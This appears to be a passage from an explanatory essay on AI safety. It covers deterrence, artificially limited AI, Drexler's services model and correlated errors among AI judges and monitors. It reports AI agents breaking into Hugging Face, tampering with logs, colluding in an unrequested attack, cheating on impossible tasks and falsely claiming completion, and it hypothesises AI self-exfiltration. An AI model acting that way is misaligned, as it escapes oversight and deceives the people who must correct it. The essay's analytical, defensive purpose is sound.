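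An AI that makes errors can also be more dangerous than a perfect optimiser in some situations. Suppose a company relies on deterrence to stop its AI from copying itself to an outside computer. An attempt has a 1% chance of success, and the company will shut the AI down if it fails. A perfect optimiser that values its continued operation would probably not try, but an AI that badly overrates its chances might. If 1,000 copies each tried once, about ten would succeed. Deterrence works only if the AI has good judgement, so a plan that looks strict can fail because the AI is less rational than its designers assumed.

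### Planning for accidents

If AI failures resemble industrial accidents, as Hägele and colleagues expect, factory precautions are a sensible model. Developers can keep backups, limit how much a single action can change, and require approval for irreversible actions. Most of these precautions would also hinder an AI causing harm on purpose.

Other precautions, such as having several copies of an AI vote on each action, work only if the errors are erratic. If training has taught every copy that tampering with a test is the best way to pass it, they will all vote to tamper.

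Hägele and colleagues themselves warn that AI could still competently pursue bad goals that people trained it to pursue. An agent can also make erratic mistakes while persisting toward a larger goal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 quarrelled and crashed their own runs, but they broke into the company anyway.

### Building in limits

Another approach is to build in errors deliberately. In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) call an AI artificially stupid at a task if its designers have limited it to match human ability. Game designers already do this when they make computer-controlled enemies miss their first shot, which shows the player where the attack is coming from. Trazzi and Yampolskiy want to do the same with general AI, because a machine with roughly human abilities should be easier to control than one with far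 greater abilities.

They consider more than 10 gigabytes of storage unsafe, because the AI could then keep nearly the whole text of English Wikipedia. They would limit its working memory to two or three items and slow its decisions as the number of options grew. They would also forbid it to rewrite its own code, or would encrypt the code to make rewriting harder.

The other proposed limits are human biases. The planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, is meant to make a takeover plan fail. Status quo bias would make the AI favour doing nothing. The spotlight effect, in which people overestimate how many others are watching them, would make the AI behave much the same whether or not anyone was supervising it.

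However, it is hard to limit a bias to its intended effects. An AI with the planning fallacy would also plan its ordinary work badly, and it might attempt a takeover that a better planner would reject as hopeless. Trazzi and Yampolskiy hope that confirmation bias would strengthen an AI's belief that it should help people, but it could equally strengthen a mistaken belief, such as Claude Mythos 5's apparent conviction that the real internet was a simulation. Trazzi and Yampolskiy acknowledge that some of these biases can cause irrational behaviour and that developers would have to use them carefully.

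They also list several limitations of the proposal. It assumes that the first general AI will be a neural network that imitates the human brain. Preventing self-improvement may be very difficult and may conflict with letting people correct the system. An AI this heavily constrained may not be generally intelligent, and extending the design could not produce a safe superintelligence. The storage limit already looks impractical, since a language model with eight billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at the common precision of two bytes per parameter, and far larger models are in everyday use.

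Even if developers could build a bias into an AI, they would have to keep it there. According to Arbital, an incoherent design might be possible but difficult, because its developers would have to resist both the optimisation that produces the agent and any that the agent applies to itself. The same problem applies to Casper's implanted weaknesses.

Developers would also have to resist customer demand. A company that sells an AI with deliberately poor planning will lose business to one that sells a good planner, and its own engineers will face pressure to remove the defect. Drexler titled one of his chapters "Competitive AI capabilities will not be boxed". Limits that barely inconvenience users are more likely to last. For example, Trazzi and Yampolskiy suggest preventing an AI from erasing its log files. Hardly any customer would pay to remove that restriction, and it would help against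 agents like those that tampered with their records in July.

### Building services instead of an agent

Drexler proposes limiting the task each AI system does without limiting its intelligence. Developers would meet the demand for general AI with a large collection of services, each of which does a bounded task. For example, a superhuman translator might have extensive knowledge of psychology, history and geophysics, but its only task would be to translate text. Training it for quality and efficiency would concentrate its computation on that task, and making plans about the future of the world would not help it translate.

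Drexler also separates developing a system from using it. A translation service, for example, doesn't improve itself, but other services develop its next version under human direction. People can test that version thoroughly before release because it won't change afterwards. AI could speed up AI research this way without any agent that rewrites itself. A systematic error in one service would also be easier to contain, because each service has a narrow job and others can check its work.

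He does not claim that this would make AI safe. Advanced services could help people build dangerous agents, give more power to people with bad intentions, and produce addictive products. He also says that the conditions for preventing agent-like behaviour from emerging among services need more study.

Some of Drexler's expectations now look wrong. He argued that general agents would offer no compelling value beyond what services could provide, but AI companies now use agents for research tasks that take people hours. He also thought that people could easily prevent collusion between AI systems, but in OpenAI's July experiment, hundreds of agents, each with a bounded job, cooperated in an attack nobody had asked for. Drexler could fairly reply that his proposal includes controlling the channels between systems, and that OpenAI's attempt to isolate the agents had failed. But the attack shows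 that giving a general model a narrow task doesn't ensure that it will stay within that task.

His proposal also depends on how different the services are. If a translator, a planner and a safety checker all run on the same model, they may look like separate systems and still make the same mistakes.

### Using AI to check AI

Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, the share that all three miss is

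0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose that half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot that all three share. This blind spot covers 5% of faults, so the reviewers together miss at least 5%, about 50 times as many as in the first calculation. Adding a hundred more reviewers with the same blind spot would not reduce the figure below 5%.

Any measure of how much models' mistakes overlap has to allow for the overlap expected by chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. If they match on 91%, they are halfway between chance and perfect agreement, which gives a score of 0.5. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a refined version of this score that counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They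 sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

Goel and colleagues also found that models grade similar models more leniently. When Qwen2.5-72B marked written answers, it accepted 71% of those from Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model had scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B 41%. The preference for similar models remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, and it extended to models from other families.

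*Great Models Think Alike* measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, and the models it tested are now old. But Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in recent models. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Two independent judges, each wrong 8% of the time, would both be wrong on about 0.6% of comparisons. At 7.7 times that rate, two models would both be wrong on about 5%.

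Statisticians can convert this overlap into an equivalent number of independent judges. If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, then

effective number of judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The average correlation among the three AI judges was 0.56, so together they supplied about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same company.

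Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this correlation, since accurate judges would all be marked wrong on the questions where the key is wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that reversing up to 10% of the reference answers at random barely changed the correlation for ten weaker judges. But faulty answers would matter more for judges that are nearly always right.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine somewhat older models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, though fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous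 sentences.

Models' errors also overlap on numerical estimates, which leave less room for interpretation. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough estimates of unknown quantities. Each model's estimates varied independently between runs, so averaging runs would reduce that variation. But the models' average errors tended to be in the same direction on the same questions, and combining the models did not reduce this shared bias. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical among human forecasters.

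The reasons for the overlap are still unclear. A common origin explains some cases, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had disclosed a connection between the models. Hossain and colleagues tested whether training on preferences was responsible, but in their small experiment it slightly reduced the correlation.

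### How much do extra checks help?

Checks can still be worth having when their errors are correlated. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson asked 27 programmers to write the same missile-defence program independently, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI, running 48 programs on a million test cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, while about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

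Ron and colleagues then had the programs vote in groups of three. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and Vieira, 2026) reports a broader test with 224 programming problems. Groups of three achieved 43% of the improvement that independent programs would have given, while groups from a single model achieved less than 30%.

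Variety among judges helps, but only up to a point. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8 because the weaker models made different mistakes. But they also made more mistakes, and on one of the two datasets the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a majority of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

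Disagreement between judges is a useful warning of errors, but agreement is little evidence that there are none. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an error all the judges share shifts their average score without making them disagree. Hossain and colleagues therefore recommend testing judges on a small set of examples with trusted answers to find out which mistakes they share. Developers could then use the measured overlap in their calculations instead of assuming that the judges make errors independently.

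### Questions without an answer key

Nobody has trusted answers for philosophy. The computer engineer Wei Dai has long worried that AI could make philosophical mistakes that no test would reveal. A society with advanced AI may have to decide which beings matter morally, or how to weigh a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. A bridge that an AI designs badly may fall down, but people could follow an AI's bad advice about what is valuable for centuries without any event that exposes the mistake. Dai also worries that AI will speed up technology much more than it improves our philosophical judgement.

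Philosophers still disagree, for example, about whether it is a mistake to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If ten models all recommended taking both, they might have found the right answer, or they might have been trained on the same books. Philosophers can test theories, for instance by looking for contradictions and counterexamples, and AI could do this more thoroughly than people can. But several incompatible theories may pass these tests, and models that judged arguments as well as people do could still share people's mistakes.

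Bowkis and colleagues argue that research on AI safety has a similar problem, because developers have to rely on indirect tests of whether a powerful AI is dangerous. Those tests may share blind spots. Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that a new system is dangerous. It then passes three tests, each of which misses one dangerous system in ten and never fails a safe one. If the tests are independent, the chance that the system is dangerous falls to about 0.025%. If all three tests miss the same 5% of dangerous systems, the chance is still at least 1.2%. Developers who wrongly assumed the tests were independent would be far too confident that the system was safe, even if every individual result were correct.

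Bowkis and colleagues discuss two possible remedies. Developers could train AI on research tasks that people can check and hope that its good judgement carries over to tasks they can't check, or they could divide a difficult judgement into parts that people can check, though existing methods lack a good way to combine correlated evidence. If neither works, people can still postpone irreversible decisions that depend on an AI's philosophical judgement, which would leave time to discover a mistake.

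### What developers assume

A leading proposal for making superintelligence safe is to have each generation of AI help assess the next. In the version Bowkis and colleagues describe, the first AI must not be scheming, each new generation must be only slightly more capable than the last, and people must be able to tell whether the assessments are sound. The plan doesn't require the AI to reason perfectly, but it assumes somebody will notice its important errors.

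In 2026, developers reported frequent and recognisable faults in their own models. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of attempts at impossible programming tasks, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible one 29% of the time. These companies don't assume that their current models are free of errors, though the figures cover only faults that somebody thought to measure.

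Anthropic's experiment in correcting ten known faults has the same limitation. Chen and colleagues add that developers will have to keep revising the benchmarks as models improve and the existing tasks become too easy. A test that exposes a fault in one generation of models may therefore be of little use for evaluating the next.

### Relying on neither assumption

Yudkowsky warns against making a safety plan depend on coherence alone, and the warning applies equally to plans that depend on an AI being irrational. Further training may remove the weakness a plan relies on, or the AI may work around it with help from other systems, and its developers may not notice.

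Developers can check whether each safeguard works both for an AI that reasons perfectly and for one that makes systematic errors. Deterrence fails if the AI misjudges its chances of success, and voting among copies of the AI fails if they all have the same wrong goal. A backup the AI cannot reach protects the data whether the AI is confused or hostile. A plan can still include deterrence and voting as extra protection, but its safety should not depend on whether the AI is coherent.
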